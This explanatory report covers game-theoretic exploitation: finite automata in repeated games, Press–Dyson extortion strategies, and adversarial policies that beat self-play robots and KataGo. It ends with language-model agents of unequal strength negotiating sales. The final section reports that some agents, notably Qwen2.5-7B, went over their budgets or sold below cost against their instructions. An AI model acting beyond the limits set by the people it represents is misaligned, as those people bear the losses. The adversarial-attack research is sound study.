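A reasoner can guard against every trader in a class by doing more computing than all of them. A weaker player can't protect itself that way, but it may not need to. Game theorists have worked out how much stronger one player must be before it gains anything from the difference, and in some zero-sum games even an enormous advantage helps it very little.

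### A small machine against a larger one

A finite automaton is a simple model of a player with limited memory. It has a fixed number of states, each of which prescribes a move. The current state and the opponent's move determine the next state. An automaton with more states can carry out more complicated strategies.

Suppose two automata play matching pennies repeatedly. Each shows heads or tails, and the larger machine wins a point from the smaller one if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The value of the game is zero, which a player could guarantee by tossing a fair coin every round. But these machines are deterministic, so an opponent who knew the smaller one's design could predict every move and win every round. The smaller player can randomise only before play starts, by secretly picking a machine at random.

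Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that this is enough protection against much larger opponents. If the smaller machine has n states and the larger one has n², n³ or any other fixed power of n, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round as n grows, so the larger machine's advantage disappears. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* proves the same result for any opponent whose size grows more slowly than exponentially in n.

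The smaller player tosses a fair coin n times in advance and builds a machine that repeats the resulting sequence forever, ignoring its opponent. The larger machine can pick up information about the sequence during the first cycle, but it can carry it into the next cycle only through its state. If it has m states, it can start the next cycle in only m ways, and each of these amounts to a fixed plan for the next n rounds. The chance that any one plan does well against n coin tosses shrinks exponentially as n grows. The chance that at least one of the m plans does well is at most m times as large, which is still tiny unless m is exponential in n.

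For example, suppose the smaller machine has 10,000 states and the larger one has 100 million. The probability that a given plan wins an average of 0.1 points per round over 10,000 coin tosses is at most e^−50, or about 2 in 10^22. The probability that at least one of the 100 million plans does so is less than one in ten trillion. The larger machine's state can hold only about 27 bits of information, far fewer than the 10,000 bits in the sequence.

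This protection depends on secrecy, because an opponent who knew the sequence could win every round with a 10,000-state machine of its own. But secrecy is unnecessary against a much smaller opponent. Neyman shows that if n is far larger than m log m, there is a fixed sequence of n moves that holds every m-state machine close to the value of the game, even machines designed to beat that sequence.

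### How large the larger machine has to be

An exponentially larger machine can win almost every round against a machine with n states. In Neyman's construction, the larger machine guesses the smaller one's next n moves at random and plays the winning reply to each. If a guess is wrong, it starts again with a new list. If all n guesses are right, the smaller machine must have returned to an earlier state, because it has only n states. The larger machine also guesses where this loop began. If that guess is right too, it can repeat its moves from that point, and the smaller machine will repeat its losing moves forever.

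A random list of n moves is right about once in 2ⁿ attempts, and the larger machine needs separate states for each attempt. Against an opponent with only 100 states, that means about 2^100, or 1.3 × 10^30, attempts.

*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) puts the threshold near 2^k states, where k is the number of states in the smaller machine. Once k is large, an opponent with more than 2.001^k states wins nearly every round, while one with about 1.999^k falls slightly short of that. The paper leaves open how much an opponent can win if its number of states grows exponentially in k, but more slowly. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proves that a single machine with about 2ⁿ states, up to a polynomial factor, can beat every n-state machine in all but a finite number of rounds, and that no machine with many fewer states can do this.

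The random sequence of 10,000 moves therefore has a class-relative exploitability close to zero against machines with 100 million states. But it loses a full point a round in the long run against an opponent with unlimited memory, which can record the first 10,000 moves.

### Weakness as a commitment

When the players' interests are not directly opposed, being limited can help. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect and receive these payoffs:

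| Your move | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Suppose a player with unlimited ability repeatedly faces a four-state machine. The machine cooperates once, then defects until its opponent has cooperated once. If the opponent defected while the machine was cooperating, the machine instead defects until the opponent has cooperated three times.

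| What the opponent does | Opponent's average | Machine's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5 | (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 |
| Defects when the machine cooperates, then cooperates three times | (5 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.25 | (0 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 3.75 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

The opponent's best response is to cooperate every time, which gives him 1.5 and the machine 4. His 1.5 is half of what he would get from mutual cooperation, but more than the 1 he could guarantee by always defecting.

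Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the weaker player's machine is connected, meaning it can get from any of its states to any other, so nothing the stronger player tries does permanent damage. The stronger player's best strategy, whichever machine he faces, is then to experiment until he understands it and play the best response to it. Knowing this, the weaker player can commit what Gilboa and Samet call "blackmail" by choosing a machine to which the best response suits the weaker player.

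A stronger player could follow the same four-state strategy, but his opponent might expect him to abandon it as soon as it stopped benefiting him. Opponents can more easily believe that a player will keep to a strategy if the player clearly can't change it.

This kind of commitment is useless in a zero-sum game, because whatever is best for the opponent is worst for the machine. Gilboa and Samet also prove that in such a game the unlimited player can drive any finite automaton down to its security level, the highest payoff it can guarantee. In matching pennies, that means the machine loses every round.

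### What a longer memory adds

The four-state machine succeeds with very little memory. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) prove a more general result for repeated games. If X remembers only the last round and never changes her strategy, Y could replace any strategy that uses the full history with one that remembers only the last round, and neither player's average score would change.

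To find that strategy, one averages Y's behaviour over everything X has forgotten. Suppose that when both players have just cooperated, the earlier rounds went well three quarters of the time, and that Y then cooperates 90% of the time if they went well and 50% if they went badly. X can't tell the two cases apart, so she behaves the same way in both. Each pair of moves therefore occurs as often as it would if Y cooperated 80% of the time after mutual cooperation, regardless of the earlier rounds. The scores depend only on how often each pair of moves occurs, so Y gains nothing by remembering more.

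Press and Dyson contrast repeated games, where every round offers the same moves and payoffs, with bridge, where a player who remembers all the cards has an advantage over one who remembers only the last trick.

However, the equivalent strategy depends on X, and Y may have to play for a long time before he can calculate it. So although some player with a one-round memory could replace Gambler, the strategy with seventeen probabilities, against any particular X, no single such player could replace it against all opponents.

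Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that if the other players' moves depend only on the last κ rounds, then a player has a best response that also depends only on those rounds. Those rounds determine how the others will behave next, so the player can work out the best action for each possible record of them, and knowing what happened earlier can't improve the choice. The proof assumes that the player gives later payoffs less weight than earlier ones.

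Finding this best response may still take a lot of computing. With two players who have two moves each, ten rounds can unfold in 4^10, or about a million, ways. The player also has to know the others' strategies, and extra memory helps it learn them. In matching pennies, the larger automaton needs exponentially many states to identify which machine it is playing.

### Extortion with a one-round memory

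Using the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, Press and Dyson give X a strategy with an extortion factor of 3. It guarantees that X's average payoff exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as Y's does. The table gives X's chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of a round and compares it with her own last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round | Chance that X cooperates next | Change from X's last move | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) |
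|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Over a long match, the changes in the third column must average zero, because X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. Every number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so the last column must average zero too. This gives a relation that holds whatever Y does:

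X's average − 1 = 3 × (Y's average − 1)

Press and Dyson derive the relation from the determinant of a matrix, and call strategies of this type zero-determinant strategies.

Y can raise his own score only by raising X's three times as much, and he does best by always cooperating. X then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 11, or about 3.73, and Y averages (7 × 3) / 11, or about 1.91.

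Y can reach the highest score open to him without understanding X's strategy. Press and Dyson simulated a Y who makes small changes to his strategy, always in a direction that raises his score, against an X who played a fixed strategy with an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they plotted, Y reached his highest possible score, 1.59, and X scored 3.94. They have not proved that this always happens. X can't raise the factor indefinitely, because Y's best score falls towards 1, which leaves him no reason to cooperate.

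X can also set Y's average score, whatever he does. For example, if she cooperates with probability 3/4 after mutual cooperation, 1/4 after only Y defects, 1/2 after only she defects, and 1/4 after mutual defection, Y averages exactly 2. She can set his average anywhere from 1 to 3, but she can't set her own.

Y may have a far better memory than X and be far better at finding improvements. X's advantage is that she knows Y will adapt to her, and she doesn't adapt to him. Y's skill at optimising therefore makes him easier to exploit.

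### Refusing to pay

An opponent Y who thinks that X might change her strategy can instead always defect. X soon does the same, and both average 1 a round, which is 0.91 less for Y and 2.73 less for X than if Y always cooperated. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Y refuses in the hope that X will lower her extortion factor, perhaps to 1, as in tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and makes the two averages equal.

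Y's refusal works only if X is watching and willing to give way. If she has left her strategy running unattended, Y hurts himself for nothing. If Y can't be made to give way, X does better to offer fairer terms.

Extortion is also less successful in a population where players meet many opponents. When two extortioners meet, each must earn three times the other's surplus over 1, so both average exactly 1. An extortioner also averages 1 against tit-for-tat, whereas two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating get 3 each. Extortioners do better against players who always cooperate, but if the two types meet at random, extortioners earn more than cooperators only while they make up less than four ninths of the population.

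*The Art of War*, a paper on the prisoner's dilemma in populations, cites a finding by Adami and Hintze that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable under evolution. These strategies can still be effective if players can identify their opponents and play differently against different ones.

A player can use a longer memory to identify its opponents. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated evolving populations for every pairing of 164 strategies. Players with long memories outperformed many strategies that do well in two-player matches. The researchers also trained new strategies for these populations, some of which developed a "handshake" that lets copies recognise one another. These results are compatible with Press and Dyson's theorem, which concerns a match against one fixed opponent.

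### Opponents who look only a few moves ahead

Foresight protected the coffee drinker from one money pump, but she lost money in another because of it. Kroer and Sandholm find that in poker-like games, a short horizon often lowers a player's payoff but sometimes has no effect on it. In their model, the exploiter commits to a strategy for the whole game, and the limited player chooses her response by scoring the positions at her horizon.

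The most profitable strategy is easy to compute only against a very simple opponent. Suppose the opponent sees everything that has happened, looks one move ahead and breaks ties by a fixed rule. She picks the move with the highest score regardless of what the exploiter plans to do, so the exploiter can work out all her choices in advance and calculate a best response in time polynomial in the size of the game.

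If the opponent looks two moves ahead, her choice depends on what she expects the exploiter to do next, so changing the exploiter's plan at one point may alter her behaviour at many others. Kroer and Sandholm prove that finding the exploiter's best plan is then NP-hard. It is also NP-hard against an opponent who looks only one move ahead if enough information is hidden from her. The problem is harder if she breaks ties in the exploiter's favour than against it.

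Kroer and Sandholm's program solved Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, in less than a fifth of a second, and usually solved KJ, a game with two kings, two jacks and 199 positions, in less than two seconds. It failed to solve a version of Leduc with 1,935 positions within two hours. An ordinary best response in Leduc takes only milliseconds to compute because the opponent's strategy is fixed. In Kroer and Sandholm's problem, the limited player's moves depend on the exploiter's plan.

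In the experiments, the limited player scored each position by its value in an equilibrium, which a real player would probably not know. In Kuhn poker, with exact scores and the exploiter moving first, a limited player who looked two moves ahead secured the value of the game, but one who looked only one move ahead did not. Adding random errors to the scores made both limited players steadily more exploitable.

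In KJ, looking two moves ahead was much better than looking one move ahead when the errors were small. When the errors were large and affected even the payoffs at the end of the game, the second move of lookahead made almost no difference. The advantage of looking two moves ahead was largest in a test where the final payoffs were free of error and the exploiter moved second.

In chess, a player with exact scores for every position could play perfectly at any search depth by choosing the move that leads to the best position. In poker, a position's value depends on how often each player reaches it with each hand, which changes with their strategies. The exploiter can therefore make the scores inaccurate by departing from the equilibrium that produced them, while a player with a short horizon may still rely on them.

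Handling the search horizon better can remove much of this weakness. Pluribus, the first superhuman program for no-limit hold'em with more than two players, also stops its search before the end of the hand. At that point, it lets each player choose among several precomputed ways of playing the rest of the hand, which keeps its plans from being overoptimistic. Kroer and Sandholm note that in two-player zero-sum games, adding enough of these continuations provably leads to an equilibrium. An opponent then gains nothing by looking further ahead.

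### When greater ability pays

A stronger player can benefit from its ability if it can predict the weaker player's moves well enough to plan against them. The exploiter in Kroer and Sandholm's model can predict these moves because it knows how its opponent scores positions. Kroer, Sandholm and a colleague later found strategies that allow for some uncertainty about those scores.

A player with more memory also has to predict its opponent early enough in the match to benefit. Even a player with unlimited memory only breaks even on average against the 10,000-move sequence during its first cycle. Neyman and Spencer report that an unlimited player can beat any k-state machine in nearly every round if the match is much longer than k log k rounds. Neyman has conjectured that the unlimited player gains almost nothing if the match is much shorter than that.

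Predicting a weaker player well may not benefit the stronger one if the weaker player can commit itself or refuse to cooperate. The four-state machine does well because its opponent can predict it. In a zero-sum game, committing or refusing to cooperate doesn't help the weaker player, so it has to rely on being hard to predict.

Randomising protects a weaker player from exploitation only if the player knows the right probability for each move. In matching pennies, the probabilities are one half each. Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium strategy for Go or full no-limit poker, so randomising alone doesn't make a player safe in those games, and more computing power can help an opponent find mistakes within a single game.

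## How weaker players beat superhuman game programs

Since 2019, researchers have trained attackers against finished game programs, and the programs have usually lost. This is surprising because the strongest programs should be the hardest to exploit if extra computing power helps a player find mistakes. Programs such as KataGo also learn by playing against themselves, which ought to remove any weakness that is easy to find. An idealised form of this self-play converges to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

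### How to train an attacker

As Timbers and colleagues did with AlphaZero, the researchers freeze a finished program, the victim, so that it doesn't learn from the games it plays. The attacker can then treat the victim's replies as part of the environment.

The attacker learns by trial and error. It gets a reward when it wins and a penalty when it doesn't, regardless of how well it plays otherwise, and it gradually shifts towards the moves that led to wins. Because the victim is frozen, it keeps making the same blunder while the attacker learns to exploit it, whereas in self-play the trick would stop working once the opponent improved.

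### A robot that wins by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained attackers for 20 million time steps against simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the attacker won 86%. The attacker lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

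To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it in the runner's input with a fixed value typical of the start of a game.

| Blocker | Wins against a runner that can see it | Wins against a runner that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it couldn't see a normal blocker, but became almost unbeatable when it couldn't see the adversarial one. The adversary therefore wins through what the runner sees, since it hardly gets in the runner's way. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average for seeing its opponent, because it could always ignore what it saw.

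Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of their games, so the runner didn't fall merely because the sight was unfamiliar. In sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It won 88% of its games against one victim but only 62% and 45% against two others, which was worse than ordinary opponents did. It did worse still when the wrestlers were four-legged robots with fewer joints, perhaps because the adversary had fewer ways to vary what the victim saw.

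None of these robots played its sport as well as a person, so they may have lost because they weren't very good. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, is a much harder test.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's neural network but couldn't inspect its weights. When their adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which would have been a mistake here because the opponent was a different program.

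The adversary started by playing at random and would have lost nearly every game to a superhuman opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early versions of KataGo, moved on to later ones as it improved, and then let KataGo search more and more positions before each move.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early and lose under computer scoring rules, much as the exploiter of AlphaZero had done. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and it found a different weakness.

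In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary, described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, first builds a small group that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary then encircles from outside and captures. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, KataGo's network puts its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

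More search made KataGo harder to beat in this way. The last column shows how far its score against the adversary fell below one half, the game's value.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | KataGo's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% | 0.47 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.22 |

The last two rows are based on few games, and each win rate could easily be off by ten percentage points. Even so, KataGo loses most of its games when it searches ten million positions a move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary never trained against a version that searched more than about 131,000 positions, so one trained against deeper search might win more often. The adversary gained nothing from searching more than 600 positions, which suggests that it doesn't win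 by looking further ahead.

KataGo seems to have lost some weaknesses and acquired others as it trained. The adversary that beat the latest network also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but it did badly against an even earlier, weaker version. That early version had different weaknesses, which the adversary had exploited at the start of its own training.

### From one program to others, and to people

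The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against either program.

People can also use the attack themselves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and then played on a public Go server without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions per move. Other people have since repeated the attack against several programs.

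### Why no ranking fits

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Strength in this group is non-transitive, meaning that nobody can rank every player above those it beats.

Rating systems are built on the assumption that players can be ranked on a single scale of strength. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. The adversary, which wins 97% of its games against KataGo, should therefore be rated about 600 points above it. Amateurs who beat the adversary should be rated higher still, far above the professionals who lose to KataGo.

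Rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of cycle, but some researchers had argued that in real games like Go, cycles become rarer as players get better. Wang and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this for players who are all trying to play well. The adversary isn't a good player, and a tournament among strong programs would never have included it. A program's record in such tournaments is therefore little evidence of how it would do against generally weak opponents who have prepared specifically for it.

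The humanoid experiment also gives no single ranking of the two runners. The one that could see did better against a normal blocker, while the blind one did better against the adversary.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

Human players can learn to avoid the ring attack from a short explanation, but KataGo remained vulnerable even after its developers trained it against the attack. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

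In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. They wanted a program that never makes a losing blunder a human would avoid, takes a lot of computing power to attack, and can overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

The first defence was the one KataGo already used, which by then started a larger share of training games from such positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an attacker against KataGo and then retraining KataGo against that attacker. The third used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program based on a transformer, in which any two points on the board can affect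 each other directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's own training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's own training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
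| Nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing power as training its victim. The other attackers all used versions of the ring, which differed in size, location and the shape of the stones inside. People find these differences minor and each version about equally easy to stop. The programs learned to handle the versions they had seen but not new ones.

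The nine rounds did make the victim harder to beat. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computation as its victim. It did well when the victim searched 512 positions a move, but stalled at a 4% win rate when the victim searched 4,096, a level the original adversary had passed quickly. Tseng and colleagues conclude that their defences make attacks more difficult but not impossible.

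The transformer result suggests that KataGo's type of network isn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would correct its mistake. But *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar weakness in a convolutional network trained on a million games between strong human players. In a test on 24 of the original adversary's games, attacks on this network had a 70% probability of success, compared with 24% for a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Self-play therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps large encircled rings are rare in both self-play and human games.

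Ju and colleagues' mixed network is a promising design, but a test on old games can't show what an attacker trained against the new network would find. KataGo's first repair had the same limitation.

### Attacks since 2024

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in other games. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the agents that lost over 90% of their games to trained exploiters played Street Fighter, a video game in which two characters fight. Some had trained against a league of different opponents, a remedy that Wang and colleagues suggest for Go, as do Tseng and colleagues. In the same study, people also tried to exploit the Street Fighter agents, and the researchers concluded from both tests that existing training methods struggle to produce strategies that resist exploitation.

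Finding weaknesses may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for many different situations in which a program plays badly, without training an attacker.

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's best human Go player, beat the Go program KataGo two games to one. He began each game with two stones on the board, a head start of about 18 points. The ring attack played no part in the match, according to the American Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives*. Shin won the second game partly by choosing a long opening sequence that filled a corner of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo treated the sequence as too complicated for its opponent to get right, but Shin had memorised the correct moves from KataGo's own analysis. He also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a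 move and could not calculate during his turns, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

Shin's victory doesn't count as exploitation if exploitation means making an opponent do worse than the value of the game. With an 18-point head start, Shin would almost certainly win every game if both sides played perfectly, so the value of the game to KataGo was close to zero. KataGo did better than that by winning one game in three.

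Morse says the obvious ring attacks no longer work on the current KataGo because its developers have trained it on those positions. He believes many other weaknesses remain, most of them harder for people to understand. He finds such attacks uninteresting because they "only exploit the current KataGo", and its developers can train it to resist each one. Tseng and colleagues' results are consistent with his view. Each repair stopped the attacks it was aimed at, but each newly trained attacker found another weakness.

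### A flaw in KataGo or an advantage of its opponent?

On one reading, KataGo was flawed long before anyone thought of attacking it. It misjudged certain positions, and an exact calculation of its worst-case exploitability in 2021 would have included the resulting loss. The attack also worked against other programs, and people learned to use it, which supports this reading. If the adversary had only memorised a sequence of moves that beat one network, a person could not have learned a general strategy from its games. The transformer program had no part in the original adversary's training, but it still lost 2.5% of its games to that adversary when searching 512 positions a move.

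The other interpretation is that KataGo loses only to opponents who have studied it. Players had used KataGo as a practice partner since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. The adversary's win rate dropped from 97% against KataGo to 6% or less against other programs, and the adversary also loses to people who know nothing about it.

Morse's estimate of KataGo's strength also supports the second reading. He thinks a perfect player who didn't know KataGo's weaknesses would beat it by about 7 points, and by 14 at most. Yet the expert who had studied the ring attack gave a KataGo bot nine stones, worth about 100 points, and won. If Morse is even roughly right, knowing an opponent's weaknesses can be worth far more than playing perfectly without knowing them.

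The two readings are compatible, because KataGo makes the error but the loss also requires an opponent who knows how to exploit it. They differ more in their uses. Worst-case exploitability would have counted the flaw, but every repaired version of KataGo would probably still get the worst possible score, like the strong chess program with one losing line. Measuring the improvement requires testing what an attacker with a given amount of computing power can achieve, as Tseng and colleagues did.

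But the second reading should not reassure a designer, because knowledge of a weakness spreads easily. When Wang and colleagues published their attack on KataGo, the program's weakness stayed the same, but any strong amateur could now read how to exploit it. The class of opponents a designer considers should therefore include anyone who can obtain a copy of the program and anyone who can learn from those people.

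### Would a victim that learns still lose?

All these attackers trained against victims that stayed the same, so a weakness found in one game was still there in the next. Their failed attempts used only computing time. Someone looking for a weakness in a trading firm's program by trading against it in a live market would lose money on every failed attempt, and might alert the firm.

Shin had much the same access to KataGo, which anyone can download, but he could also learn during the match. In the first game, an odd early move convinced him that KataGo was trying to exploit him in particular, and he played too defensively. He changed his approach for the second game, and KataGo could not adapt.

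A victim that learned from its games would probably recover against an attacker that never changed. In the nine-round contest, each new version of KataGo learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time when it searched 256 positions a move. But KataGo's developers needed about five months of training to make it safe from the original adversary, though very little of that training involved rings. A match would end long before a program learning this slowly had improved.

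If both sides keep learning, the victim may need less computing power than its attackers. In the nine-round contest, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while attackers are still looking for a weakness, so that the attackers' practice games train the victim too. But this works only if the attackers have to practise on the victim itself. An attacker with a private copy can prepare in secret, win until the victim catches up, and then return with another variation.

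Learning can also create new weaknesses. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner solely against the adversary that lay on the ground, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to get past a normal blocker. When they mixed in games against a normal blocker, the blocker won 57% of the time, up from 48% before the retraining. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original, now by tripping them.

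Changing its behaviour from one game to the next does not by itself make a program safe. *AlphaExploitem* describes a poker program that uses a record of earlier hands to adjust to its opponent. An attacker could copy the entire program, including its method of adjusting, and practise against the copy over whole matches instead of single hands. The attacker could then learn to lose some early hands on purpose if that led the program into a larger mistake later.

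## What happens when language models of unequal strength trade

The attackers that beat KataGo had trained against a copy of it, but someone buying a used bicycle has usually never studied the seller and only wants a good price. Since 2025, researchers have had language models negotiate ordinary deals like this, with stronger and weaker models acting for the two sides. The weaker models usually get worse terms, but circular preferences are rarely the best explanation.

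Suppose a woman pays $65 for a bicycle she could have had for $40. A trader may have exploited her circular preferences through a series of swaps. She may have consistent preferences but bargain badly. She may not know what such bicycles cost, or she may have believed a sad story from the seller. She is $25 worse off in every case, so an experiment can identify the cause only if it holds some of these possibilities fixed.

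### Two models in one market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what to buy and sell and at what prices, and the agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees later carried out the deals from one of the Opus-only runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

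In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. When Anthropic compared prices for the same items across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and rival buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

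Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, differences between the owners or their goods are unlikely to explain the price gaps. Both models worked from the same interviews, so Haiku didn't start with worse information. The gaps arose in single sales, so they weren't money pumps, which require a series of offers. The remaining explanations are poor bargaining and susceptibility to persuasion, which the experiment can't separate because the agents negotiated in free conversation. Anthropic adds that Opus may have found better trading partners, in which case the price comparison overstates Opus's skill at haggling.

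The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, without knowing which was which. That split could easily be chance, although a survey of 28 people could also miss a modest preference. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices.

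### Buyers and sellers of different strength

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over cars, electronics and houses. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Both sides knew the retail price, and the seller also knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

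The table covers 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The last column compares the average payment with what DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from a copy of itself.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
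| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

GPT-3.5 sold at prices 14% lower, which Zhu and colleagues describe as earning 14% less. Its profit fell by a larger percentage because its costs stayed the same. If a dealer paid $20,000 for a car and would have sold it for $25,000, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $5,000 to $1,500.

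Sellers had more information than buyers, but every model had the same information when selling. Worse information therefore doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 sold for less than DeepSeek-R1, except for anything GPT-3.5 revealed to buyers in conversation. In a separate test with six sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers. But better prices didn't always bring more profit. o3 got the biggest discounts when buying and was very good at keeping its prices up when selling, but it closed fewer deals than most models and made less money in total than GPT-4.1.

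Some agents agreed to deals that their instructions forbade. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Stronger bargainers didn't always make fewer of these errors. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest over-budget rate, 0.4%, while o3's was 2.7%.

A sale below cost is a sure loss, because it leaves the seller worse off than no sale whatever turns out to be true. But the loss takes only one trade, and the seller knows both its cost and the price. A mistake in comparing the two, or a failure to follow instructions, is a more plausible cause than cyclic preferences.

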